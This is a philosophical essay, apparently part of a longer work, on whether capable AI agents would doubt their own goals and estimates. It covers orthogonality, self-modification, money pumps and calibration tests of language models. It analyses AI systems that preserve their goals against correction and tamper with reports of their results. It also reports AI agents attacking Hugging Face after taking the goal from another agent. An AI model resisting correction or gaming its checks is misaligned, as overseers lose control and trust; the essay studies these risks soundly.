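In 2012 Gary Marcus suggested in the New Yorker that an all-powerful computer with the goal of maximizing human pleasure might put us all on an intravenous dopamine drip. Richard Loosemore (2014), in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, argues that this story contradicts itself. He imagines the programmers reminding the machine that its reasoning sometimes leads to conclusions that conflict with the evidence, and telling it that the drip is an example. The disaster happens only if the machine replies that it doesn't care.

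Loosemore concludes that people who tell such stories assume a "Doctrine of Logical Infallibility". Under this doctrine, once the machine has reached a conclusion, it can't consider that its reasoning might have gone wrong, whatever the evidence. But the machine would also know that it is fallible. Some of its concepts apply only vaguely to the world, its probabilities contain errors, and its engineers keep revising its methods. It also has to cut its searches short, so its conclusions may depend on where it happened to stop. Loosemore finds it incredible that an intelligent system could know all this and still act as if it were never wrong. He expects it to notice the conflict and redesign itself so that many weak constraints, including a check on what its programmers intended, influence everything it does.

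*Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, Loosemore's longer version of the essay on LessWrong, adds an argument from the machine's history. If the machine ignores overwhelming evidence of a mistake about the drip, it has probably always ignored such evidence. In that case, it could never have learned enough to become superintelligent, meaning far more capable than people in almost every field.

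This is a good argument about beliefs. A steel producer that thought its furnace was at 1,500 degrees when every thermometer read 900 would produce little steel. People still make similar arguments about goals. *Why They Disagree* (2025) breaks down speakers' arguments about AI risk into chains of causes. It found four speakers who argued that genuine intelligence rules out single-minded catastrophic goals, partly because a system intelligent enough to destroy the world could also reason about ethics.

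### Knowing and caring

One of the first readers to answer Loosemore on LessWrong imagined programmers who write a rule, B001, that they hope captures benevolence, when people mean something else by the word, B002. A superintelligent machine with the goal of maximizing B001 would discover the difference, but this would give it no reason to switch to B002. Critics of Loosemore often sum up the point with the slogan "the genie knows, but doesn't care."

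Suppose two machines can either put people on the drip or help them in ordinary ways. If "happy" means a certain brain chemistry, the drip scores 100 and ordinary help scores 40. If it means what most of us mean by it, the drip scores −100 and ordinary help scores 60. The first machine's utility function is the brain-chemistry scores. The second machine's goal is to do whatever its makers meant. Both start with a credence of 0.9 that their makers meant brain chemistry.

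The makers then protest, which they would do 1% of the time if they had meant brain chemistry and 99% of the time if they had not. By Bayes' theorem, each machine's credence that they meant brain chemistry falls to 0.009 / (0.009 + 0.099), or about 0.08.

| | Before the protest | After the protest |
|---|---|---|
| Credence that the makers meant brain chemistry | 0.90 | 0.08 |
| First machine: drip / ordinary help | 100 / 40 | 100 / 40 |
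| Second machine: drip / ordinary help | 80 / 42 | −83 / 58 |

Both machines have conditionalized correctly and now hold the same belief about what their makers meant. The first goes ahead with the drip because its utility calculation doesn't include that belief.

"Infallibility" could therefore describe a machine that keeps believing its conclusion despite the evidence, or one that pursues a goal its makers regret giving it. Only the first machine ignores evidence. Loosemore conflates the two in the speech he writes for the programmers, in which they call a design error that conflicts with their intentions a "perfect example" of a reasoning error. The programmers made that design error, but the machine may have worked out exactly what will happen if it uses the drip, including how much people will object.

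The argument from the machine's history has the same weakness, since a machine can learn chemistry, engineering and psychology well while pursuing a goal that we would hate. The argument has some force as a point about development, because engineers would probably notice if a machine had interpreted its instructions bizarrely from the beginning. But a flawed goal can look fine for a long time, as the flawed reward models did in Gao and colleagues' experiments.

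### A formula or something to find out

Loosemore thinks designers could add "checking code" that compares the machine's plans with what the programmers say they intended. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the writers he criticizes, had called this an extremely good idea but warned that it might fail, because a machine with a preference for satisfied programmers might satisfy them most fully by rewiring their brains. Loosemore asks why the machine wouldn't check with them first. In the longer version, he adds that designers could give efficiency a lower priority than the check.

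His answer works if the check is a condition on every action, including the rewiring, but not if the programmers' approval is just another quantity for the machine to increase. So the designers still have to specify what counts as asking and whose answer counts.

Loosemore and his critics disagree mainly about what a goal is. The critics think of it as a formula that already assigns a score to every outcome. Loosemore thinks of "make people happy" as an instruction whose meaning the machine still has to find out, as the second machine in the table does. Dearnaley's value learner also has this kind of goal, and it would be dogmatic if it ignored a protest.

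But this kind of goal also has a fixed part. The second machine can learn that its makers didn't mean brain chemistry, but nothing it learns about their intentions can show that it ought to care about their intentions. If a designer let it question that too, it would need a further standard to decide by.

Today's chatbots bear little resemblance to a machine built around a hand-written formula. Their developers first train them on vast amounts of human writing. According to *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, this plausibly gives them human-like concepts of helpfulness and honesty early in training, although a system can understand such concepts without being motivated by them. It should therefore be easier to point a machine to what people mean by happiness than Loosemore's opponents once feared. Whether the machine then aims at it depends on the rest of its training.

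### Can anyone learn a final goal?

Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, doubts that any interesting goal could start out as a complete formula. Even "maximize paperclips" leaves open whether to count staples, paperclips 20 nanometers long, or paperclips that nobody can ever use because the machine has turned all the paper and people into paperclips. Programmers can't settle every such question in advance, so the machine will have to learn part of its goal.

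Questioning a final goal runs into a problem that Petersen calls Hume's dilemma. If an agent changes its final goal for a reason, it must have judged the goal by some standard, and that standard looks like its real final goal. If it has no reason, the change is arbitrary and the agent has learned nothing. Yet people seem to learn what they want. For example, Ebenezer Scrooge comes to value good company over money, and most readers think he has improved his values, not merely swapped them.

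Petersen's solution is specificationism, the view that some practical reasoning consists of making a vague aim more definite. The standard for this reasoning is overall coherence among an agent's beliefs and aims, which he thinks is substantial enough to guide reasoning but too formal to be another goal. To be coherent, an agent must change a goal that both requires and forbids paperclips under 20 nanometers long. It must also change a goal of making paperclips out of a material that it discovers does not exist.

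Coherence can also count against goals that seem definite. Derek Parfit described a man who cares about his future pain in the usual way, unless it will fall on a Tuesday. He would choose an agonizing operation next Tuesday over a milder one on Wednesday. Parfit thinks this preference is irrational, even though the man has no false beliefs. Petersen borrows Sharon Street's version, in which Hortense books painful surgery for a Tuesday to save a little on anesthetic. She knows that when Tuesday comes she will be horrified and cancel, so she has to plot against herself, perhaps by hiring thugs to drag her to the hospital.

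Hortense's plans conflict, and she can discover this without any evidence that pain on Tuesdays is bad. A similar conflict is hard to find in the steel producer, which wants the same thing every day and never has to hire anyone to restrain it. Coherence can require an agent to settle whether staples count as paperclips, but many coherent goals are appalling. Petersen himself mentions Allan Gibbard's example of a Caligula who consistently tries to maximize suffering.

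### Hume and the orthogonality thesis

David Hume argued that reason serves the passions and can't produce one by itself. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) applies this to AI, arguing that a machine will use its intelligence to achieve its goals and will not conclude that they are pointless. On the Humean view, beliefs are supposed to fit the world, so a mismatch is a reason to change the belief. When the world doesn't match a goal, the agent has a reason to change the world instead. If there is less steel than the steel producer wants, that isn't evidence that it should want less. A final goal is neither true nor false, so an agent that never revises one isn't ignoring evidence against it.

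This view is close to the orthogonality thesis, which is that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal, but the thesis doesn't depend on it. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. He allows for exceptions to the thesis, such as a very simple system that couldn't represent a complicated goal, or an intelligent system that wants to be stupid and soon becomes so.

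Bostrom points out that even if Hume was wrong, and believing that something is good can motivate an agent without a desire, a machine might have other desires strong enough to override that motivation. Or it might be extremely intelligent without ever forming the belief. He makes a similar point about Parfit's man, whose indifference to Tuesdays may be irrational but who could still be excellent at planning.

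The orthogonality thesis is only about which combinations of intelligence and motivation are possible. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* separates the claim that almost any combination is possible from the claim that a highly intelligent agent is almost equally likely to have any motivation. The second claim is much stronger and doesn't follow from the first. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) presents the thesis as the claim that training a very capable system doesn't guarantee that it will care about human welfare or the moral good.

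*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that the thesis wrongly assumes that intelligence and values are completely separate. What an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish, so evolved intelligence is full of values from the start. This may well make some combinations of intelligence and goals unlikely, at least in organisms. But the fact that a mind's intelligence developed to serve its needs gives it no reason to think those needs are mistaken.

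### Müller and Cannon's objection

The usual argument that superintelligent AI might destroy humanity combines the orthogonality thesis with the claim that such an AI is a realistic prospect and would escape human control. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, think the argument uses "intelligence" in two senses. People who predict superintelligence imagine something like human intelligence but more of it, which would include the ability to reflect on goals, while people who defend orthogonality mean only the ability to find good means to a given end. Müller and Cannon accept that orthogonality holds for this instrumental intelligence, but they see no reason why a machine that surpasses us at everything couldn't also think about its goals and revise them.

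They also cite Vassend's remark that nothing in formal decision theory prevents an agent from updating its utility function and leaving its probabilities alone. This is true, but such an update doesn't give the agent evidence against its goals. After the positive test, the doctor with the tumour patient could keep her credence in type A at 0.4 and multiply each of her scores by the probability of a positive result for that type of tumour. The operation would then be worth 0.4 × 81 + 0.6 × 4 = 34.8, and the drug 0.4 × 54 + 0.6 × 12 = 28.8. Dividing both figures by 0.48, the overall probability of a positive result, gives 72.5 and 60, the same values she got by conditionalizing. She has used her scores instead of her credences to account for the test result, which is not evidence that she was wrong to want her patient to live.

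Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that a superintelligent machine could reflect on its final goal but would rarely revise it. To decide whether preserving ecosystems is a better goal than making paperclips, a paperclip-making machine needs a standard for comparing them, and its only standard is the number of paperclips. If it switched because it found a worthier goal, Häggström would say that its final goal had never been just to make paperclips. In one of his exceptions, a stronger AI threatens to destroy every paperclip unless the machine adopts a new goal, and promises it a mountain of paperclips if it does. The machine then changes its goal because doing so will result in more paperclips, without having found anything wrong with the old goal.

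Müller and Cannon also imagine a superintelligent machine whose goal is to win at Go. People who worry about AI expect the machine to realize that it can't win if someone turns it off, and that killing everyone would improve its chances. Müller and Cannon ask why it would not also realize that killing everyone has negative utility.

Häggström answers that the machine could consider the claim that killing everyone has negative utility and reject it. Greater intelligence should make an agent less likely to accept falsehoods, and if "negative utility" means fewer wins at Go, the claim is false when killing everyone leaves the number of wins unchanged. If it means more suffering, the machine can agree that killing everyone would cause suffering and still not care.

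So the machine could think about ethics, contrary to what Müller and Cannon suspected. But a moral realist will deny the assumption in Häggström's answer that "better" and "worse" either refer to the machine's own goal or describe facts it has no reason to care about.

### If there are moral facts

Moral realists believe that some moral claims are true regardless of what anyone wants. If it is a fact that people matter more than steel, an agent that cares only about steel is missing something. But moral realism alone wouldn't make every intelligent agent change its goals. Häggström points out that any sufficiently intelligent agent would also have to be able to discover the moral facts, and anyone who knew them would have to be moved to act on them. He calls these claims together the "Moral Realism Tall Order".

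If the Tall Order holds, most of his reply to Müller and Cannon fails. He admits that his argument is partly circular, because it assumes that a stable goal like making paperclips is possible. He is skeptical of the Tall Order but would give it a probability strictly between 0 and 1. He isn't sure what that probability would mean, since the Tall Order may not be the kind of empirical claim that standard decision theory deals with. Bostrom is less troubled by moral facts of this sort. He argues that even if everyone who fully understands them is moved by them, a machine could be brilliant at planning and still lack whatever ability it takes to understand them.

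Realism alone doesn't make the steel producer dogmatic either. If it has no way of discovering that people matter, it is ignorant. If it knows that they matter and keeps making steel anyway, its fault is not in its beliefs. It is dogmatic only if it keeps a belief about what matters despite evidence or argument that ought to change that belief.

### Acting on moral doubt

Some agents want to do the right thing but aren't sure what that is. The philosophers William MacAskill, Krister Bykvist and Toby Ord argue that this uncertainty should guide the agents' choices, much as uncertainty about facts does. Suppose a woman in a restaurant has a credence of 0.2 that eating meat is seriously wrong. She values eating it at −100 if it is wrong and at 5 if it isn't, and she values eating vegetables at 0 either way. The expected value of the meat is 0.2 × (−100) + 0.8 × 5 = −16, so she should order the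 vegetables, even though she thinks eating meat is probably fine.

This calculation needs a common scale, as does the doctor's average over two utility functions. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord recommend the calculation only when the moral theories can be compared on such a scale, and otherwise turn to methods more like voting.

Elizabeth Harman and Brian Weatherson deny that moral uncertainty should play this role. They agree that doubts about facts matter. If the woman is cooking for a friend with a dangerous nut allergy and isn't sure whether the soup contains nuts, she shouldn't serve it, even if it turns out to be safe. But they think that if eating meat is in fact permissible, her moral doubts don't make it wrong to order it. If it is wrong, Harman thinks that being sincerely convinced otherwise doesn't excuse her.

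Weatherson explains the difference by what a good person cares about, such as her friend's life and the pain of animals. On his view, she doesn't also need to care about rightness as such, and somebody who is moved mainly by the thought that an act might be wrong is making a fetish of morality. This seems too hard on ordinary conscientious people. Someone can care about animals and not know how much their pain matters compared with other things, and wondering what would be right is a natural way to think about that.

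If a machine turned people into steel, Harman and Weatherson would say the fault lay in what it valued. Giving it well-judged moral doubts would not remove that fault. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord can say that doubt ought to restrain the machine, but the doubt will do so only if the machine cares about acting rightly. If its utility function counts only tonnes of steel, even a credence of 0.9 that it is acting wrongly will not change any of its calculations.

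### When a goal can be dogmatic

An agent is most clearly dogmatic when it refuses to question an instrumental goal, which it pursues as a means to something else. If the steel producer keeps an old furnace running because it thinks the furnace is efficient, and ignores records showing that the furnace wastes ore, the producer is being dogmatic and will make less steel.

The charge of dogmatism also applies to goals that refer to something the agent has to find out. A doctor who aims to give her patient what he wants on reflection can be dogmatic about what that is. People often have to find out what their own goals are, too. Bostrom notes that we may not know precisely what our final goals are and want our beliefs about them to change as we learn about ourselves. A woman who insists that she cares only about her career, even though it makes her miserable and she often neglects it for her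 garden, may be ignoring good evidence about what she values.

Other goals rest on a belief about what is right. Suppose a doctor prolongs life no matter what because she thinks morality requires it. A realist can call her dogmatic if she refuses to consider arguments that morality doesn't require it. A Humean can say the same if her view depends on a factual mistake, such as the belief that dying patients nearly always want more time. When a goal is merely vague, like "maximize paperclips", an agent can be unreasonable if it refuses to resolve a contradiction, though there may be several equally reasonable ways to resolve it.

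It is not a mistake in reasoning never to question a final goal that is fully specified, consistent, and wanted only for its own sake, unless something like the Moral Realism Tall Order is true. If the steel producer has such a goal, other people would have excellent reasons to stop it, but they couldn't do so by showing it more evidence that they would rather live.

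## Would capable agents come to reason about themselves in a Bayesian way?

The steel producer can refuse to question its goal without making a mistake in reasoning. But it might come to doubt its goal, forecasts and estimates if becoming more capable changes how agents think. Premise 3 of the case for Bayesian self-uncertainty is the prediction that it will. People have defended this prediction by pointing to agents' ability to improve themselves, the losses that inconsistent agents risk, theorems about what competent agents must contain, and what a nearly well-designed agent would conclude on reflection. Each of these arguments could succeed for an agent's model of the world but fail for its utility estimates or its final goal.

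### Agents that improve themselves

In 2008 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that sufficiently intelligent systems will tend to make themselves more rational. An agent that decides badly gets less of what it wants, so it has a reason to fix whatever causes the bad decisions. The argument works well for beliefs about the world. A steel producer with a wrong model of its furnace makes less steel, which gives it enough reason to correct the model.

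Omohundro drew the opposite conclusion about goals. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) recounts his argument that an intelligent system will try to preserve its goal, because the goal is more likely to be achieved if future versions of the system pursue it too. So even if he is right about everything, self-improvement gives an agent no reason to doubt its final goal.

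Utility estimates are a harder case. Suppose an agent chooses between option A, with a noisy estimate of 2 and a true value that averages 1.0, and option B, with a reliable estimate of 1.3 and a true value that averages 1.29. An agent that trusts its raw estimates picks A and loses 0.29 on average. A Bayesian correction would prevent this loss, but if the agent evaluates the correction with its raw estimates, it will reject it, because it will expect to lose 0.7 by picking B. It will accept the correction only if it compares its past estimates with the results and trusts them less where they were wrong, which means it already treats its estimates as fallible.

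David Krueger, a machine learning researcher, has a more general doubt of this kind. In *Let's talk about "Convergent Rationality"*, he discusses the thesis that AI systems become more rational as they become more intelligent. He suspects that imperfectly rational agents will sometimes try to become more rational, but that they can't cross certain limits this way. He compares this to counting through the ordinal numbers. Someone who starts at 0 and keeps adding 1 will pass every whole number but never reach ω, the first infinite ordinal. To get to ω + 1, she would have to start at ω.

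Krueger's main example is a program that learns to classify data. Some cases are ambiguous, so it can't get a perfect score by making better predictions. It could get one if the test contained only one kind of case, and an agent that cared about its score would try to make that change. In Krueger's experience, ordinary learning algorithms don't try, even when they can. He thinks the best argument against convergence is that rationality looks like a design choice, since engineers can build a system that ignores the long term or has a flawed model of its surroundings.

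There is also evidence that such limits can fail. Krueger recalls a system with no memory that learned to store information in its environment. He also thinks that training on a complex enough task can produce a system that contains its own goal-directed search, because this may be the simplest way to do the task. And he thinks random changes and selection may push AI systems past limits that self-improvement would leave in place. But these possibilities concern how far a system plans and pursues goals, and a system could become much better at both and still take its raw estimates at face value.

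One commenter on Krueger's essay imagines an agent that is perfectly rational except that it has a credence of 1 that 51 (which is 3 × 17) is prime. No evidence can change its mind. If it builds a successor, though, it has no reason to include the same certainty, because it expects any intelligent agent to work out that 51 is prime. The successor then discovers the truth, so the error disappears even though the original agent never doubted itself. This works only because the agent doesn't care whether its successor starts out with the belief, so it wouldn't work for the steel producer, which cares a great deal whether its successor wants steel.

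### Trading in a circle

The argument from exploitation starts with a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved about preferences between gambles. Levine (2026) states it in *Math for AI Safety*, a survey for mathematicians. Suppose an agent's preferences satisfy four axioms:

- Completeness: for any two gambles, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, then it likes A at least as much as C.
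- Continuity: if it prefers A to B and B to C, then some mixtures of A and C are better than B and others are worse.
- Independence: mixing two gambles with the same third gamble, in the same proportion, doesn't change which it prefers.

An agent that satisfies the axioms of expected utility theory behaves as if it were maximizing the expected value of some utility function. If agents that violate the axioms lose out to agents that don't, competition should favor expected utility maximizers.

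A farmer choosing among three horses shows how a violation can cost money. She ranks them by strength as A, B, C, by speed as B, C, A, and by temper as C, A, B. She prefers whichever of two horses wins on more of these criteria, so she prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, and she would pay $10 for each improvement. She owns C. A dealer trades her B for C plus $10, then A for B plus $10, then C for A plus $10. She now has the horse she started with and $30 less, and the dealer can begin again. This is a money pump, which resembles the Dutch book against the farmer's credences about rain but exploits her preferences.

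Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, doubts that this argument can show that advanced AI systems will behave as expected utility maximizers. One problem is that nobody has found a money pump for violations of continuity. Suppose an agent prefers A to B and B to C, but would take B over any gamble with the slightest risk of C. It will pay a penny to remove a 10% risk of C, a 0.01% risk, or an even smaller one. The agent gets something for its penny each time and never suffers a sure loss, though the spending may seem extravagant.

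Another problem is that being exploitable in theory may do very little harm in practice. The dealer has to know the farmer's preferences, want to take advantage of them, and have the right horses. If he wants her money, he can lie about the horses' ages instead, and consistent preferences won't protect her from that. Bales points out that many company boards decide by majority vote, which can produce the same kind of cycle as the farmer's three criteria, and that these companies survive in highly competitive markets. There is even some evidence that many animals come closer to satisfying the axioms than people do.

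Consistency also has drawbacks. An agent that describes the world in fine detail cannot feasibly calculate expected utility exactly, and developers could spend the effort of making an agent consistent on improving it in other ways. An inconsistent agent may also not want a consistent successor. If the farmer's successor ranked the horses A, B, C, the successor would pay to exchange C for A, although the farmer herself prefers C. Bales concludes that the threat of exploitation may push AI systems toward expected utility maximization, especially in situations they often meet, without making them fully satisfy the axioms.

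### A doctor with no opinion of her own estimates

Completeness is the axiom that matters most for Bayesian self-uncertainty. A doctor who has never considered whether her estimates run high may be unable to rank bets on that question. If this always left her open to a sure loss, she would have a practical reason to form a credence about her own errors.

Suppose a ticket pays $100 if her estimates for operations run high. She has no preference between the ticket and $50, or between the ticket and $49. (Someone who valued the ticket at exactly $50 would prefer it to $49, so this isn't ordinary indifference.) If a bookmaker sells her the ticket for $50 and then buys it back for $49, she loses a dollar through two trades she had no objection to.

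She can avoid the loss with a simple policy of never accepting anything she likes less than something she has already given up. She may still exchange $50 for the ticket, but she will then refuse $49 for it. She can follow this policy without forming any credence about her estimates. The philosopher Elliott Thornley has argued that arguments from exploitation can't establish completeness for advanced AI systems. Bales suspects that they can, but he is asking whether we can model an AI system's behavior as expected utility maximization, while Thornley is asking whether the system will really decide that way.

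Someone who saw the doctor pay $50 for the ticket and refuse $49 for it could describe her as having a credence of at least 0.5 that her estimates run high. If she had instead started with the ticket, sold it for $50, and then refused to exchange the $50 for a ticket paying $99 on the same condition, the observer would describe her as having a credence of at most about 0.5. Each description fits what she did, but it comes from the order of the offers rather than from anything she thinks about her estimates. Bales himself notes that any behavior fits some combination of probabilities and utilities. Avoiding exploitation therefore doesn't require her to have an opinion that her old cases could correct.

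### What competent agents must contain

Some recent theorems start from an agent's success at its tasks and assume nothing about its preferences. The simplest illustration is a doctor who scores a cure as 100 and a failure as 0. Suppose we know that the drug cures 60% of patients with either type of tumour and that surgery cures 20% of those with type B. We vary the proportion of patients with type A, tell her the proportion, and watch what she does. If she switches from the drug to surgery when the proportion passes 4/7, she is acting as if surgery cures 90% of type A tumours, because

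(4/7) × 0.9 + (3/7) × 0.2 = 0.6.

In 2024 Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt turned this method into a general theorem. Levine explains that it applies to an agent that continues to do well when somebody changes how parts of its environment work or hides some of its observations, and tells it about the change. An observer who knows the agent's utility function can use its decisions to reconstruct an approximate causal model of everything in the environment that affects its utility, or an exact model if the agent always makes the best decision. A thermostat doesn't qualify, because it will make a cold room colder if someone connects it to an air conditioner instead of a heater. The theorem also assumes that the agent's decision doesn't alter the conditions that determine how well the decision turns out, so it doesn't cover long chains of consequences.

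Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, cover agents that plan. Their agent takes a goal as an instruction, such as reaching certain states in a certain order. The environment has finitely many states, the agent can see which one it is in and can get from any state to any other, and the chances of moving between states never change. The agent always makes the same choice in the same circumstances. For every goal of up to *n* steps, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible. If *P* is the true probability that an action leads from one state to another, an observer can recover *P* from the agent's choices with an error of at most

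√(2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ))).

For *P* = 0.7, *n* = 101 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most about 0.07. An agent that succeeds only a tenth as often as it could (δ = 0.9) on goals of 10,001 steps still reveals *P* to within about 0.02.

The proof gives the agent a choice between two incompatible goals. Suppose a steel producer must run a furnace ten times, and each run produces good steel with probability 0.7. Before the first run, the producer pulls a left lever to aim for at most *k* good batches or a right lever to aim for more than *k*. When *k* is 6, the right lever has the better chance of success, 0.65 to 0.35. The left lever becomes the better choice when *k* is 7, with a chance of 0.62 to 0.38. If the producer switches from the right lever to the left as *k* goes from 6 to 7, an observer can infer that the furnace works about 70% of the time, and more runs would make this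 estimate more precise.

In an experiment with 20 states and 5 actions, Richens and colleagues recovered accurate models even though their agents failed completely at some goals. They also prove that the method gets no information from an agent that cares only about the next step, since such an agent can act optimally without its choices revealing how the environment works.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose at random and to environments they can't fully observe. Randomness makes it harder, but still possible, to infer what an agent has learned. If δ is 0.1 and the levers' chances are 0.65 and 0.35, the agent must pull the better one at least 78% of the time, so an observer who asks repeatedly can find out which it favors. The method fails only when the two chances are nearly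 equal. For agents that randomize, Cifuentes requires δ to be less than one half.

An agent that can't see everything has to keep track of what is hidden, as the doctor does with her credence about the tumour's type. But Cifuentes recovers a model of the environment, which includes things like how often the test is positive for each type. Two doctors could agree on this model and still have quite different credences about the same patient.

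These theorems come closest to establishing premise 3, but only for the world model. They recover a single estimate of each probability and don't show that the agent has any credence about how accurate that estimate is. Richens and colleagues make clear that they have proved only that the agent's choices contain a model, not that the agent plans with it or knows what it contains. Like the nurse who followed a written rule, an agent could reveal a cure rate without thinking about it. The theorems also don't describe how an agent should learn. Richens and colleagues expect that agents in very complex environments will need to keep learning as they act, but they don't show that this learning must follow Bayes' rule.

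Some facts about the agent do get into the model. If a robot's grip slips one time in ten, that is part of what happens when it tries to lift something, and a robot that does well at long tasks has to allow for it. A tendency to overestimate how good its options are is different, because the theorems don't treat the agent's calculations as part of the environment. They also take the agent's goal as given, so performing well on every goal we give it is no evidence of whether it would question one.

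### Dearnaley's basin of attraction

Only Roger Dearnaley's convergence argument covers final goals. He thinks that any sufficiently capable AI, not only a value learner, is in a basin of attraction if its goals start close enough to human values, and will correct its remaining errors. In a made-up example, a number *d* measures the mismatch between the AI's goals and ours, and each time the AI revises its goals, *d* changes to *d*/2 + *d*². The AI fixes half the mismatch but adds *d*² in new errors because its judgment is still off. The basin is every starting value below 0.5. From 0.4, the mismatch falls to 0.36, then 0.31, and eventually to almost nothing, while from 0.6 it rises to 0.66, then 0.77, and keeps growing.

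An AI that never revised its goals would stay at 0.4, however intelligent it was. In *Requirements for a Basin of Attraction to Alignment*, Dearnaley's first requirement is that the AI "must have a willingness to update its utility function", or whatever else it uses to rank outcomes. This includes understanding that its present utility function can't judge a replacement. The second is that the AI cares about what people want, and the third is that it can do the difficult research involved without making its goals worse.

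Only the third requirement is mainly a matter of ability, but Dearnaley offers an argument that could lead an AI to the first two. He says that living things get their purposes from evolution and anything they make gets its purpose from its maker. An AI that understood this would take its makers' intentions as its purpose and want somebody to fix any mistakes they made in its goals.

Purpose in this sense is a fact about where a thing came from, and the steel producer could accept that fact without wanting to change its goal. Dearnaley doesn't claim the argument would persuade every AI. He thinks an AI simply trained on a great deal of human writing would very probably pick up human self-interest, which would almost certainly put it outside the basin. If he is right, a system could become highly capable by an ordinary method and still not converge.

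### Judging a new goal by the old one

Everitt and colleagues examine mathematically what an agent would do if it could rewrite its own utility function. Suppose the steel producer's utility is its output as a fraction of the maximum possible, and it expects to score 0.8. It could rewrite the function so that every outcome scores 1. It would then have no reason to work and would produce nothing. Whether it makes the change depends on how it evaluates the future.

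| How it evaluates the change | Keep the goal | Rewrite the goal |
|---|---|---|
| By its future utility function | 0.8 | 1 |
| By its present utility function, expecting to act as before | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| By its present utility function, foreseeing how it will act | 0.8 | 0 |

The first kind of agent rewrites its goal eagerly, and the second is indifferent, so it might do so by accident. The third keeps its goal. Everitt and colleagues prove that if an agent of the third kind starts with the best policy for its original utility function, every policy it later adopts will also choose the best actions by that function. It may rewrite itself to run faster, but not to change its goal. The proof assumes the agent knows what each modification would do, and it covers only situations the agent actually gets into. It also doesn't rule out other kinds of cheating. For example, a chess program of this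 kind won't change its goal of winning, but it might tamper with the software that reports who won.

This result seems to contradict Dearnaley, but the two are compatible if an agent's present utility function already favors correction. Suppose a machine treating the violinist counts only years of life. Like the doctor after the positive test, it values the operation at 72.5 and the drug at 60. It expects that talking to the patient has a 0.4 chance of replacing its utility function with one that prioritizes the hand, in which case it would use the drug. By its present function, talking is worth 0.6 × 72.5 + 0.4 × 60 = 67.5, which is less than the 72.5 it expects from operating without talking, so it avoids the patient.

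A machine whose goal is to do what the patient wants will ask him, as the uncertain doctor would. The theorem allows this, because the answer changes the machine's beliefs about the patient but not its final goal. Everitt and colleagues likewise warn designers that if learning replaces an agent's initial utility function, an agent of the third kind will want to turn itself into one that doesn't learn. Dearnaley's nearly aligned AI can correct its goals only if its designers have avoided this problem, however intelligent it becomes.

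### Agents that may have no fixed goal

All of this assumes that the agent has a utility function to protect. Dearnaley notes that current agents based on large language models typically don't contain an explicit one. Developers often train agents by reinforcement learning, which scores their actions with a numerical reward. Levine points out that agents often don't adopt this reward as their goal, particularly when they later work in conditions unlike those of their training. He adds that no theory yet predicts which goal an agent will get from its training.

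Goals can also come from an agent's instructions. In July 2026, AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Levine says that hundreds of them got the goal of hacking the site from another AI agent rather than a human. An agent that can acquire a goal from a message is very different from the steel producer, and there is little reason to expect it to defend that goal as Everitt and colleagues' third agent would.

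This weakens the case for goal preservation but gives little support to premise 3. A goal that can change easily may change for the worse, and Everitt and colleagues' first agent shows how an agent might replace a demanding goal with a trivial one. Another commenter on Krueger's essay doubts that anything systematically moves an AI's goals in a particular direction, apart from chance and programmers who rewrite the code. Selection might, since people will keep the systems they find useful. But an agent that drops one goal because a new message gives it another hasn't learned that the first was mistaken, and it need not have had any credence about whether it was.

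## Do current AI systems track their own uncertainty as a Bayesian would?

If capability brings Bayesian self-uncertainty, more capable AI systems should show more of it. Researchers can test this on language models by asking them for probabilities or by measuring the probabilities they assign to possible next words. Most studies of this kind concern a model's beliefs about coins, customers or world events. In a few, researchers ask a model how likely it is to succeed at a task, which is closer to premise 3 because the belief is about the model itself.

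### Calibration and the martingale test

An agent is well calibrated if 80% of the claims it is 80% confident in are true, and likewise for every other level of confidence. If a doctor gives each of fifty operations an 80% chance of success, about forty should succeed. If only twenty-five do, she is overconfident. If half of all operations succeed and she says 50% every time, she is perfectly calibrated but can't tell anyone which operations to avoid. Researchers therefore also measure discrimination, which is how often an agent gives a higher estimate to a randomly chosen success than to a randomly chosen failure. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect judge scores 1.

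The martingale test checks whether changes of mind go in a predictable direction. A Bayesian can't expect hers to, because her credences form a martingale, a sequence in which the expected next value always equals the present one. Before her test, the doctor with the tumour patient could expect her credence in type A to average 0.48 × 0.75 + 0.52 × 0.077 = 0.40 afterwards, the same as before. If she knew that an hour's thought always made her surer of whatever she already leaned toward, she should either be surer now or trust the hour's thought less.

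A Bayesian with a bad prior can satisfy the martingale condition by her own expectations and still be badly calibrated. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) therefore treats the martingale condition separately from calibration. It examines whether a model's own predictions fit together over time and leaves aside whether they match an external truth, which may not be well defined for ordinary questions.

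### Do larger models update more like Bayesians?

A language model can pick up a pattern from examples in its prompt without further training. Many researchers had suggested that it does this by something close to Bayesian inference. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) tested this idea in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, using the martingale property. They imagine a drug company with results for 50 of the 100 patients in a trial. The company could ask a model to predict the next patient's result directly, or have it make up results for some other patients first. The made-up results contain no new information about the drug, so the two methods should give the same prediction on average.

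They ran simpler versions with coin flips, numbers drawn from a bell curve, and short descriptions of patients with or without a symptom and a disease. The models included Llama 2, Mistral, GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and, in some tests, GPT-4. After seeing 50 coin flips, most models passed when they generated 25 more, with GPT-4 the main exception, but failures were more common when they generated 100. On the bell-curve numbers, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 failed the test with patients.

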